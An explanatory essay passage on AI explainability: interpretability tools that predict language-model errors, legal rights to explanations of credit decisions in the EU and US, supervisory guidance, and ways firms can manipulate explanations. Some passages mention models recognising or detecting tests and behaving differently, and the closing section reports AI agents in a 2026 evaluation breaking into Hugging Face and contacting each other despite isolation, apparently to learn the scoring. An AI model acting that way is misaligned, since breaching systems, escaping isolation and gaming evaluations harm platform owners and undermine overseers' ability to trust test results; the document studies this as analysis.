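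Where the tools did help, the task was different from CHIVE's. If the secret word is "tree" and nobody has mentioned trees, a tool output about trees is a strong clue. In the randomNum case, the words "max" and "min" are already visible in the prompt, so a description that merely mentions them doesn't help the predictor work out whether they caused the error. The tools can therefore reveal hidden content without showing which part of a prompt caused a response.

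The way researchers plant a trait can also make it unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a single subject, such as false facts about baking, leaves traces in a model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. Mixing other data into the training set mostly removed these traces. The training data for the models in the secret-word game was 90% general chat, so such traces may not explain the oracle's success there. But Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that how easily a trait could be detected varied greatly with the training method, even among models that showed the trait about equally often. More realistic training often made the trait harder to detect, so audits of planted traits may overstate how well the tools would find naturally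 occurring ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a success with behaviour that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the tool's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. Those descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The tool may not have been necessary, though. When Karvonen and colleagues gave the older Claude Opus 4.1 only a description of the behaviour, its first guess at the cause was right in 9 of 10 attempts.

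### Signals that predict errors

A model's activations can contain information about an answer before the model writes it. Researchers often extract this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from cases where they know the outcome. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe to predict whether a small Qwen model would solve each of 444 programming tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.88 before the model had written anything, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length.

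Prompt length is a weak comparison, because someone who read the task might also recognise that it was difficult. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether an answer would be correct from the first 48 pieces of text in the model's reasoning. It scored 0.76, against 0.64 for a simple classifier that used the visible words, but a language model trained to predict correctness from the text did better than the probe.

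Internal signals may be most useful when success depends on what a particular model knows. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier that saw only the question scored 0.74 at predicting whether the model would answer reasoning problems correctly, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. A medical question may not look difficult even if the model has never learned the answer. Internal signals can add little once the model has answered. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the model's output improved error detection by 0.002 to 0.06.

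In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answers would be correct by first identifying steps the model uses to solve a task. For example, a model may decide whether a price falls within a range by checking it against the lower and upper limits. For a new question, the researchers copied the internal result of such a step into the model's processing of other questions and checked whether it led to the same answer. If it didn't, the model had probably not used its normal method, and its answer was more likely to be wrong. This approach improved the average score by about 14% over earlier methods on unfamiliar inputs, such as prices in lira instead of dollars.

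A signal like this can be useful without being an explanation that a user can apply. If a probe gives a high risk of error, a programmer knows to check the code carefully, but not what to change in the prompt. The explanation that "max" and "min" cause Gemma to make errors suggests a fix and helps the programmer predict what might happen with other names. The programmer can also use it without access to Gemma's activations, which a probe needs every time. Huang and colleagues' method comes closer to an explanation, but researchers can use it only after they have worked out how the model solves the task.

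### What CHIVE could not test

CHIVE's predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This ruled out methods like that of Huang and colleagues, as well as a useful way of checking a natural-language autoencoder. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the autoencoder's description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's processing. The model changed its rhyme to fit about half the time, which is better evidence of a cause than the description alone.

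The results may also not apply to rare failures or to behaviour with many small causes, because the behaviours selected were unexpected, fairly common and mostly traceable to a specific part of the prompt. The highest possible score is unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

Anyone who can run the model can measure these effects instead of predicting them, by changing "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", collecting 30 responses and counting the errors. Internal tools would be more valuable for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. Anthropic reports finding signs of this with natural-language autoencoders on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that making test prompts more realistic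 tended to reduce the signs. Šekrst and Geld object that the tool might be detecting artificial wording or a familiar test format, which would produce the same pattern even if the model had no belief about being tested.

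## What the law requires an explanation to tell the affected person

A refused loan applicant usually can't inspect the model's activations or repeatedly test the model on edited applications, so what they learn depends mostly on what the law requires the lender to disclose. European and US laws require explanations to be accurate, but they require little information that would help someone predict the next decision.

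### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances too weak. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information.

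Dun & Bradstreet appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this didn't let her understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The Vienna city authorities, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already done enough, so CK challenged their decision in the Vienna Administrative Court.

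That court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score sent to CK indicated very good credit, although the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court listed what the company should disclose at a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
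- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information. All this would have allowed forward simulation, because someone could have used the formula and the ranges to calculate the score for a different age or address. They could then have used the list to check whether such calculations matched the company's real scores.

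The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, how much of this the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. However complex the system, the company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step does not meet this requirement.

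The judgment comes closest to prediction where it suggests that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation concerns the decision already made. The CJEU left the national court to decide whether it was enough, and didn't say how many changes a company should describe or whether the same answer should hold for a later application.

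The GDPR lets people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest an automated decision. According to the CJEU, the explanation exists mainly so that people can do the last two effectively. To contest a decision, CK needs to know what the company did with her data, so the words "actually applied" require faithfulness rather than simulatability. They also cover the contradiction in her case, since the company must explain how it arrived at the profile that led to the refusal.

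According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The matching paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data, although the general duty to explain the procedure suggests that the company must also explain how it used them. The difference matters for prediction because CK could learn almost nothing from a bare list of inputs about the effect of changing one.

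The ruling helps CK less in checking whether an explanation is faithful. The judges did not adopt the expert's list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The ruling overrode an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. A judge might therefore see the whole formula while CK receives a summary. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that companies prepare simple explanations partly to avoid disclosing their algorithms.

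The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. As Arthur Cox explains, the CJEU interpreted this broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The company that calculates the score may therefore owe an explanation even if a different company refuses the customer.

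### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisation using them, such as a bank, to interpret their outputs and use them appropriately. The developer's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and any changes to the system that the developer has planned in advance. A bank could use this information to predict how often the system will be wrong, and perhaps for which kinds of applicant. Article 13 doesn't require anyone to pass the information on to those applicants.

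Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part. A loan officer who relied on a score would therefore have to explain what part it played. A counterfactual might be a good way to do so, but Article 86 doesn't require one.

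The two articles now have different start dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* applies to it.

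Article 86 already gives people the right to an explanation, but they may have trouble using it. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The amended law also exempts high-risk systems in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank could argue that the scoring model it introduced in 2026 remains exempt until a major redesign. If retraining on new data doesn't count as a redesign, some borrowers could wait years to use this right.

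### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse, they must either give the specific reasons or tell applicants of their right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official commentary on Regulation B.

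The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't omit a main reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because its connection with repayment isn't obvious. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The applicant then has to guess the direction of the effect, which a feature attribution would have shown.

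Lenders also have some choice over which reasons to give. For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts several ways of finding the factors on which an applicant did worst. One compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, and another with the average for all applicants. Here is a made-up scorecard with a pass mark of 145:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
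|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 22 |
| Income | 40 | 52 | 58 |
| Credit history | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| Total | 110 | 147 | 146 |

The applicant's largest gap was 20 points on length of residence when compared with people who just passed, and 18 points on income when compared with everyone. Both answers are accurate, but they could lead the applicant to different conclusions about what to change. Neither includes how much improvement is necessary. If the applicant matched the people who just passed on both residence and income, the total would be 142, which is still a refusal.

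The CFPB has changed its position on how to apply these rules to AI. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample checklist if that reason didn't reflect the real one (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The agency's *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* stated that lenders may not use technology for which they can't give accurate reasons. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew the 2023 circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

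The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing the guidance did not remove it. The CFPB changed Regulation B in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns reasons for refusal. The best known removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

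*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, telling lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons even if their model is proprietary or impossible to interpret. The circular's number and subject closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so this could be a mix-up, and lenders should check with the CFPB before relying on it.

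### When advice turns into a prediction

The statement "You would have been approved for $40,000" describes a past decision, but it becomes a prediction once the applicant reapplies for that amount. None of these laws requires the lender to keep the old model or to honour that statement.

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 36%. For one applicant, the estimate is 16% plus half a percentage point for every $1,000 requested. The applicant requests $60,000, which gives an estimate of 46%, so the lender refuses. The lender truthfully tells the applicant that it would have approved $40,000, which would have given an estimate of exactly 36%.

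The applicant spends a year saving the other $20,000 and then applies for $40,000. Meanwhile, more borrowers have defaulted and the lender has retrained its model. The new model's risk estimate for this applicant starts at 18% instead of 16% and comes to 38%, so the lender refuses again. This time it explains that it would have approved $36,000. Both explanations were correct when the lender gave them, but the applicant followed the first one and was still refused.

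The first explanation was fragile because it named the smallest change that would have been enough, which put the applicant right at the cut-off. Suppose that retraining is as likely to lower this applicant's estimated risk as to raise it, and that the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The chance of a second refusal then depends on how much margin the advice included:

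| Loan amount in the advice | Estimated risk under the old model | Chance of refusal after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 36% | 50% |
| $36,000 | 34% | 16% |
| $32,000 | 32% | 2% |

Safer advice is harder for the applicant to follow, since asking for $32,000 means finding another $8,000 elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Kaivalya Rawal, Ece Kamar and Himabindu Lakkaraju proved that advice that is easier to follow tends to be more likely to fail when the model changes. They also retrained models on later data, data from other places and corrected data, and found that each kind of update could invalidate the advice. Researchers have since developed methods to search for advice that would survive a range of possible updates.

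The failure rate depends on the model, the data and the size of the update, so there is no general rate to give applicants. These experiments also apply the advice to records in a dataset and assume that people follow it exactly, but following it may change something else. For example, a person who is told to earn more might move to a better-paid job, and the model may then count their shorter time with their current employer against them.

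A lender could solve much of this problem by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, such as six months, if nothing else in the application changes. The applicant could then rely on the promise even if the lender changed the model.

### Audits of explanations that companies give users

A lender's explanation is hard to check without access to the lender's model. Explanations of adverts are easier to check, because researchers can buy adverts, choose who should see them and compare these choices with the explanations users receive. In 2018, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues used this method to audit Facebook's answers to "Why am I seeing this ad?"

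Researchers found that Facebook's explanations of why users saw an advert were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an advertiser had combined several characteristics, such as interests, Facebook showed only one of them and tended to pick the most common. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a harmless one that applied to many more people. A user who read the explanation would expect the advert to reach a much wider group than it did. Facebook has since changed its explanations, so these results describe an older system.

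In 2024, Sepehr Mousavi, Krishna Gummadi and Savvas Zannettou published a similar audit of TikTok's explanations for recommended videos. They used automated accounts, so they knew exactly what each account had done. Many of the explanations were too generic to be much use, and some gave reasons that didn't match the account's behaviour. Adverts and videos matter less to people than loans, and companies may take more care over explanations that the law requires. But it emerged in court that the information CK received also appeared to contradict the decision.

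There is little evidence on how often people use an explanation to contest a decision successfully. The process can be slow. CK won a final ruling in 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU was still deciding what the company had to tell her. Those proceedings covered only the explanation for refusing her a phone contract, not the refusal itself. Even good statistics on appeals would be hard to interpret, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Researchers would have to compare similar people who received different explanations to find out whether explanations help.

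### Whether people are owed reasons anyway

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't help anyone predict the next decision. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of unpaid debts that belong to someone else with the same name. If the notice mentions the debts, the applicant can point out the mistake without knowing how the model would treat any other application.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, brings together philosophers' arguments that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, make their own choices and take part in decisions about them, and that institutions need to give explanations for their power to be legitimate. On this view, making a system more accurate doesn't remove the duty to explain. The argument about speaking up for oneself may also support explanations that help people predict future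 decisions, since people advancing their own interests need to plan their next application as well as contest the last decision.

Others argue that accuracy matters more than explainability. Alex London argued in 2019 that choosing a less accurate but explainable system could leave patients undiagnosed or expose them to unnecessary tests. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors can be justified in trusting a reliable system that nobody can explain. By their standard, a system that predicted criminality from people's faces would not be reliable even if it scored well on tests, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Maya Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without explaining individual decisions.

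Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when people have the final say. In one of the experiments he cites, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

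These experiments show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. In Jabbour's study of hospital clinicians, heatmaps did little to protect people from a biased model. Buijsman accepts that current explanations usually fall short of what his argument requires.

The argument from accuracy is weaker in lending than in medicine. A hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but a lender that refuses someone never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan, so its accuracy figures come mainly from the people it approved. Even a system known to be right 95% of the time would be wrong about one applicant in 20, and those it wrongly refused would need to know the reasons to challenge the decision.

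Buijsman proposes that organisations can use unexplainable AI to support a decision if a person makes the decision and can explain it without referring to the AI's output. For instance, an AI system might point a loan officer to documents that need checking, and the officer would then decide based on what the documents show. This proposal would rule out refusals like CK's, which the score largely determined. It wouldn't necessarily make the next decision easier to predict, because another officer might weigh the same documents differently.

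## What explanations let supervisors and auditors find out

A supervisor is a public authority that oversees firms in a regulated sector such as banking. It can ask a lender for documentation, test results and records of thousands of decisions, while a refused applicant sees only one decision. But most of this material comes from the lender, which may have reasons to present its model favourably.

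### What supervisors expect

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities, such as approving loans or calculating how much capital a bank must hold. The paper was written for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with bank and insurance supervisors. It examines guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple of them mention explainability, but many imply it, for example by requiring independent reviewers to judge whether a model is conceptually sound, which is hard to do if nobody can follow the model.

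The guidelines also require more checks on riskier models, and a lack of explainability tends to raise a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explanation therefore matters most for models that are hard to explain.

Supervisors use "interpretability" to mean understanding how a model works inside, which can include "describing what it will predict given an input". Where that is impossible, they accept an explanation that gives reasons for the model's outputs. A bank could give such reasons and its supervisor might still be unable to predict the next decision. When a firm has to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors, FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, also examines how the system behaves under different conditions.

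Banks themselves may not understand the models they use. In a 2024 UK survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a model from another company as unfit for use if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it. Japan's supervisor lets banks validate such models with the best information available.

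The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers use explanation tools such as SHAP or LIME alongside complex AI systems. Where the risks are high or these tools are too limited, it suggests that insurers consider simpler models. It expects auditors and supervisors to receive more technical detail than policyholders.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five faults of explanation methods. The examples in this table are invented:

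| Fault | What a supervisor might see |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation cites income, but the model relied mostly on the loan grade |
| Instability | Two nearly identical applicants get very different explanations |
| Failure to generalise | An explanation fits the bank's sample but not its other borrowers |
| No ground truth | Two methods disagree, and no accepted measure shows which is right |
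| Misleading interpretation | A wrong explanation sounds convincing |

They conclude that supervisors could allow some models with these problems. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. If the complex model performed clearly and significantly better, and fell only a little short of the explainability standard, the supervisor could allow it with safeguards. These include frequent tests of whether outputs stay stable, human oversight, and circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme conditions. The bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

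For models that calculate capital, supervisors could allow only certain uses or set a stricter output floor. Suppose the standard rules require $100 million of capital, the bank's model calculates $60 million, and the floor is 80% of the standard amount. The bank must hold $80 million. The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model, but it also reduces the benefit of a good one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues present these safeguards as policy options but did not test how well they work.

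### How the guidance has changed

Three US bank regulators have since replaced the 2011 guidance covered in that review. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (17 April 2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It sets no enforceable standards, so regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

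Explanations play a small part in the new guidance. When reviewers can't practically evaluate a model's theory, they may use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. More of the guidance is about comparing outputs with real outcomes and checking whether performance changes over time.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its handbook on the subject. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, if a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, the 2021 handbook required banks to decide whether the model was explainable enough for its use. In the bulletin announcing the withdrawal, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

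Examiners can use a separate framework from the OCC (2026) to evaluate what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents and systems that make credit decisions. Its 16 components include testing, performance monitoring, and documentation and auditability. None has "explanation" in its title, though "Reporting & Transparency" may cover it.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for US state supervisors, which oversee about 79% of the country's banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

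Canada has given explanations a larger role. Its financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published its final *Guideline E-23* on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. Financial firms had asked for more guidance on explainability, and the guideline now covers it at several stages of a model's life. Before building a model, a bank must consider how explainable it needs to be. Reviewers later check whether the model meets that requirement, and the bank reviews the requirement again at deployment. But OSFI lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if safeguards compensate for them or the people responsible for the model justify its use. The rules take effect on 1 May 2027.

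Supervisors may eventually be able to produce explanations themselves. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025), a partnership with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, aims to build a prototype that supervisors can use to examine banks' models independently. The project's page, which dates from its launch in August 2025, lists it as ongoing and contains no results.

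### When the firm chooses the explanation

A developer looking for faults in a model wants an explanation that reveals them, but a lender under investigation for discrimination may not. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest undermines post-hoc explanations. The firm usually chooses the model, the explanation method, and the method's settings and comparison data. Several explanations may be defensible for one output, so the regulator can't easily show that the firm picked the wrong one.

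What an explanation shows can depend heavily on the method used to produce it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compares six feature attribution methods and reports interviews with 25 data scientists. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, and whether they raised or lowered the output. The data scientists had no principled way to settle these disagreements and often relied on personal preference or rules of thumb.

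A firm could exploit this disagreement without falsifying anything. Suppose each of six methods has a 20% chance of omitting a sensitive feature from its list of main reasons. If the methods err independently, there is a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) that at least one list omits the feature, and the firm can submit that list. Real methods share some of their errors, so the figure would differ in practice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several methods. This would help only if the firm had to report every result, so that the supervisor could see the disagreement.

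A firm can also design a model to produce a misleading explanation. LIME and SHAP explain a model's outputs by testing it on artificial inputs, many of which don't look like real cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated in real cases but not on the artificial inputs, so the explanations could hide the discrimination. The deception was generally more effective against LIME than against SHAP. A regulator therefore can't treat an attribution that shows no discrimination as proof that the model doesn't discriminate, though these deliberate demonstrations don't measure how often firms do this.

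An explanation can be used to deceive a supervisor even if the model is unaltered. In *How Do I Fool You?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed that an explanation can match most of a model's outputs while leaving out a prohibited feature that the model uses, because other features correlate with it. Like the interest-rate rule in the credit case, such an explanation can pass a test on ordinary cases. To detect the omission, a supervisor would need cases in which that correlation does not hold.

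Bordt and colleagues argue that regulators need access to the model to check a firm's explanation properly, but that with this access they can often investigate the model directly and may not need the explanation.

This argument is strong when a regulator needs proof, but explanations can still provide leads. The lender discussed later in this section uses 518 variables, which form 133,903 pairs. A regulator can't test every pair thoroughly, and an explanation might suggest which to test first. A false explanation can also be evidence against the firm if the firm's own records contradict it. The firm has less freedom to mislead if the regulator chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data in advance.

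### An economic model of audits

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses a game between a lender and a regulator in which the regulator chooses the explanation. The lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between groups or more caution about a recession.

The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, so it sees only a summary, the weighted sum of a few variables that best fits the model's outputs. The regulator sets the weights this summary must have, and the lender then chooses the most accurate model whose summary has those weights. The analysis assumes that the regulator knows how the data behave and where its aims differ from the lender's, and that the summary isn't falsified.

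A made-up case shows why the choice of variables matters. Half of all applicants have defaulted before, and 30% have a credit line secured on their home. The two features are independent. The lender gives people with such a credit line a higher repayment score because they usually repay, but the regulator wants their score to be lower because they are more likely to default in a recession.

| Applicants | Regulator's preferred score | Lender's preferred score |
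|---|---|---|
| No past default, no credit line | 90 | 84 |
| No past default, credit line | 80 | 94 |
| Past default, no credit line | 70 | 64 |
| Past default, credit line | 60 | 74 |
| Average without a past default | 87 | 87 |
| Average with a past default | 67 | 67 |
| Average without a credit line | 80 | 74 |
| Average with a credit line | 70 | 84 |

Past default accounts for most of the variation in the lender's scores, so a general-purpose summary would report the average score by past default. But those averages are the same under the lender's scores and the regulator's preferred scores, so a regulator who saw only them would find nothing wrong. The averages by credit line show how the two sets of scores differ. If the regulator requires the averages by credit line to be 80 and 70, the lender's best response is to adopt exactly the regulator's preferred scores.

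The regulator could instead restrict the lender to a simple model that uses only past default. People without a past default would score 87 and everyone else 67. The average squared difference from the regulator's preferred scores would be 21. For the complex model, it would be 84 with the past-default summary and zero with the credit-line summary. A simple model is therefore better than a complex one only if the complex one comes with the wrong explanation.

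Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let *L* be the lender's preferred scores and *R* the regulator's. Write *E*(·) for the average squared error that remains after the best approximation by a weighted sum of the permitted variables. The regulator does better by allowing a complex model with an explanation if

*E*(*L* − *R*) < *E*(*R*)

Using the explanation's variables to summarise the disagreement must be easier than using the simple model's variables to summarise the scores the regulator wants. The best explanation summarises the disagreement with the smallest error. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explanation.

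The researchers tested the idea on credit bureau records for about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model combined decision trees and used 518 variables, while each explanation and each simple model used five. In one test, the regulator wanted a smaller gap between minority and other applicants. The researchers estimated minority status from names and addresses, and the credit models did not use it directly. The lender approved anyone with an estimated repayment probability of at least 85%.

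| Model and restriction | Approval gap | Squared error in predicting repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 points | 0.103 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 points | 0.114 |

Both explanations led to a smaller approval gap and less error than either simple model. Most of the improvement came from requiring any explanation, and targeting removed the rest of the gap. However, this was the gap at one cut-off. With the targeted explanation, minority applicants' estimated repayment probability was still 4 points lower on average, so a lender with a different cut-off might still have an approval gap.

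In another test, the regulator worried about a recession. The researchers added 50,000 rejected card applicants and assumed that all would default in a recession and none in normal times. The targeted explanation only slightly reduced the share of recession defaulters whom the lender approved, from 64.8% to 63.5%. The squared error fell from 0.178 to 0.156 in a recession but rose from 0.093 to 0.125 in normal times.

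Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender and the regulator both prefer a complex model with an explanation to any simple model. Their recession figures only partly support this. With normal times weighted at 80%, the lender's average error is 0.131 with the complex model and targeted explanation, 0.123 with the simple model it would choose for itself, and 0.142 with the simple model the regulator would choose. The lender therefore prefers the targeted explanation to the regulator's simple model, but not to its own.

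The results give regulators a reason to decide what they are worried about before requesting an explanation. They don't address the objection that lenders can manipulate explanations, because the analysis assumes that the lender can't falsify the summary. A real regulator may also not know where its interests differ from the lender's, and a targeted explanation could miss a problem that nobody has thought of.

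### Tests, statistics, logs and monitoring

A regulator has other sources of evidence, and each answers a different question:

| Evidence | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Which features might have driven this output? | Reasons the method or the firm leaves out |
| Test on chosen inputs | What is the output for this input, or after this change? | Inputs nobody tries, and models that behave differently under test |
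| Outcome statistics | How often did decisions turn out badly, and for whom? | The cause, and how refused applicants would have done |
| Logs | What did the system receive and output, and which version was running? | Anything the firm didn't record |
| Monitoring after release | Has the system's performance changed? | Harm that occurs before anyone notices the change |

Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 15% from elsewhere. The difference might arise because applicants in the district have lower incomes or larger debts. To test whether the address itself affects decisions, the regulator could take real applications from the logs, change only the address and run them through the model again. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single changed decision proves that the address mattered for that applicant. Repeating the test on a thousand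 applications would show how often it matters.

If no decision changes, the model doesn't use the address directly in those cases, but it might use something related to it, such as the branch where the person applied. An explanation that lists the branch among the main reasons would give auditors a reason to test the branch next. That test would supply the proof, and its result would hold even if the explanation were wrong.

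Testing needs safeguards too. A firm could give the regulator a different model from the one it uses, or a model could detect unusual test inputs, as the models built by Slack and colleagues do. The regulator can guard against both by rerunning logged applications and comparing the outputs with the decisions customers received. Where the law allows, it could also submit realistic applications without identifying them as tests.

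Tests before release can't show how a model will perform after conditions change. Monitoring can reveal a problem, but often late, since it may take two years to find out whether a borrower defaults. Blattner and colleagues warn against judging firms only by results, because a rise in defaults could come from reckless lending or from an unexpected recession. In the 2021 version of their paper, they add that a careful lender judged this way might refuse every risky applicant to avoid punishment if the economy worsened.

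For most questions about what a model will do next, a direct test is better evidence than an explanation, as it was for the language models in the CHIVE experiments. Explanations are more useful when a regulator doesn't know what to test, can't run the model, or has to investigate a past event.

### Explaining the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had taken part and that many more had been in contact with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

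These findings let outsiders attribute the break-in to a large group of agents instead of a single faulty one, and to a failure to keep them apart. METR's title refers to the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, but a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its actions, so outsiders still have to infer why the agents took part.

If METR is right about the motive, similar behaviour is more likely in other evaluations that hide their scoring. Developers could test this by running the same tasks in a secure environment, with and without telling the agents how they are scored. Until someone does, the explanation is a reasonable hypothesis about where the risk is higher. It gives no estimate of how often such incidents would happen.

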